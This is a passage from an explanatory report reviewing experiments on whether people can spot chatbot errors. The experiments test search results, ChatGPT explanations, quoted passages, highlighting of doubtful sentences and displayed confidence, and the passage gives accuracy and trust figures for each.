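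The rise in trust is unlikely to cancel out a halving of errors, because answers without citations already scored 7.73 out of 10 for trust, so the score could not double. In a larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons, a statement of confidence, both or neither. These additions had only small effects, and ratings often did not differ from those for the plain answer.

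Readers in the same experiment were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of incorrect answers at 3.63. One incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, which gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. The participants saw only a screenshot, so they could not click through to any sources.

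### An experiment on detecting errors with search results

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help people who do look at them. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA and had language models write three answers to each: one true, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. For the question of what happens if you swallow gum, the true answer was that it generally passes through the body undigested. The minor hallucination was an added claim that gum can often block the intestines. The major hallucination was that the gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

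Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each kind. A control group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw Google's top three results, which were the same for everyone. A third group had to run a search themselves, using a suggested query or their own, and upload a screenshot of the results. The table gives the average accuracy rating from 1 to 5 and, in brackets, participants' confidence in their ratings.

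| Group | True answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 (3.91) | 3.66 (3.53) | 3.01 (3.74) |
| Fixed results | 3.99 (4.09) | 3.37 (3.57) | 2.65 (3.68) |
| Own search | 4.16 (4.32) | 3.42 (3.73) | 2.63 (3.90) |

Search results helped people detect both kinds of error. The gap in scores between true answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.32 points without results to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches. About nine in ten sets of results included a correct answer, but minor hallucinations scored above the midpoint of the scale even with results.

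People who ran their own searches were more willing to accept true answers than people shown fixed results, but they were not significantly better at spotting false ones. They were also more confident when rating true answers and major hallucinations. Both groups saw equally relevant and correct results, so the researchers suspect that people discount evidence a chatbot offers in its own support.

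This experiment shows what checking can achieve, but it doesn't show how often people choose to check, because the third group had no choice. People without search results rated minor hallucinations well above major ones, which supports the worry that if a chatbot makes fewer but subtler errors, readers may believe a larger share of them.

### When the explanation is convincingly wrong

A person checking a claim can read the sources or ask a model to read them and explain whether the claim is true. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to be hard to judge. Some participants saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs.

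People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% with the paragraphs, and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the explanation no longer looks like the better tool when the claims that ChatGPT got right are separated from the 22% that it got wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
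|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people followed it 65% of the time and did worse than with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently did not sense a problem. Those who did not follow the explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that confirmed it. Readers may lose this clue as models improve, since Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

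At the rates in the table, people would judge more claims correctly with the explanation than with the paragraphs if the model were right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with the explanation and 78% with the paragraphs. Today's models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5, so a reader in a hurry may well do better with the explanation. But that reader would still believe most of the model's errors, which makes the explanation a poor choice where a single error could do serious harm. These percentages are rough because each group had only 16 people and saw few wrong explanations.

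Si and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to argue both sides of a claim. This reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations but made them less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right, because the model could invent support for the false side. For example, when asked to defend the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, it stated that he did, although he ranked fifth.

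### Showing the quoted passage

A quotation next to the claim saves the reader from opening a page and searching it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who liked excerpts for this reason and generally preferred sources that expand within the answer over pop-up panels. The researchers also cite studies in which people often ignored links but engaged more with evidence that expanded in place. Ouyang and Narechania found that students hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time, nearly twice as often as they clicked, so a quotation that appeared on hover would reach more readers than one behind a link.

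Showing readers evidence doesn't necessarily correct their mistakes. Adding the paragraphs to a wrong explanation raised people's accuracy only from 35% to 43%, which could be due to chance. However, ten paragraphs of nearly 190 words each are much harder to use than one sentence, and none of these experiments compared short quotations with links alone.

### Marking doubtful sentences

A program can check an answer and highlight sentences that may be wrong. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting text according to its factual accuracy made answers easier to validate and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept errors but more likely to reject correct answers.

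How much readers benefit depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are unsupported, and the checker marks 8 of those and 5 of the other 90. Readers who follow the marks will believe 2 unsupported sentences instead of 10, but they will doubt 5 supported ones. They may also trust the 2 missed sentences more than before, because those appear to have passed a check. Real checkers make such mistakes, and about a third of VeriScore's rejections were wrong.

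### Displaying confidence

A chatbot can also state how sure it is. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some people saw a label for high or low confidence, some saw a figure of 85% or 30%, and others saw a sentence about whether sources agreed. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They evidently gave these signals little weight, since a reader who took 30% literally would have expected the answer to be wrong.

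The interviews suggest one reason. Some people took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. A developer should at least explain what the number means. The experiment assigned confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was correct, so it does not show how much a reliable signal would help. Trust fell furthest when people learned that a high-confidence answer was wrong, which shows the harm an unreliable signal can do.

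Si and colleagues suggest using the estimate to show readers the explanation when the model is probably right and the retrieved passages when it is probably wrong. Readers then don't have to interpret a percentage, but this design also fails when the model is confidently wrong.

### Asking readers to search

Nahar and colleagues suggest that chatbots for fields such as law and health care require users to run their own search, perhaps with a single click. Their experiment supports this design better than most of the others, because people who searched recognised both true and false answers more accurately than the control group. However, requiring a search may make a chatbot less popular. Both groups with search results rated the chatbot lower overall, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the control group, apparently because they had seen more of its mistakes.
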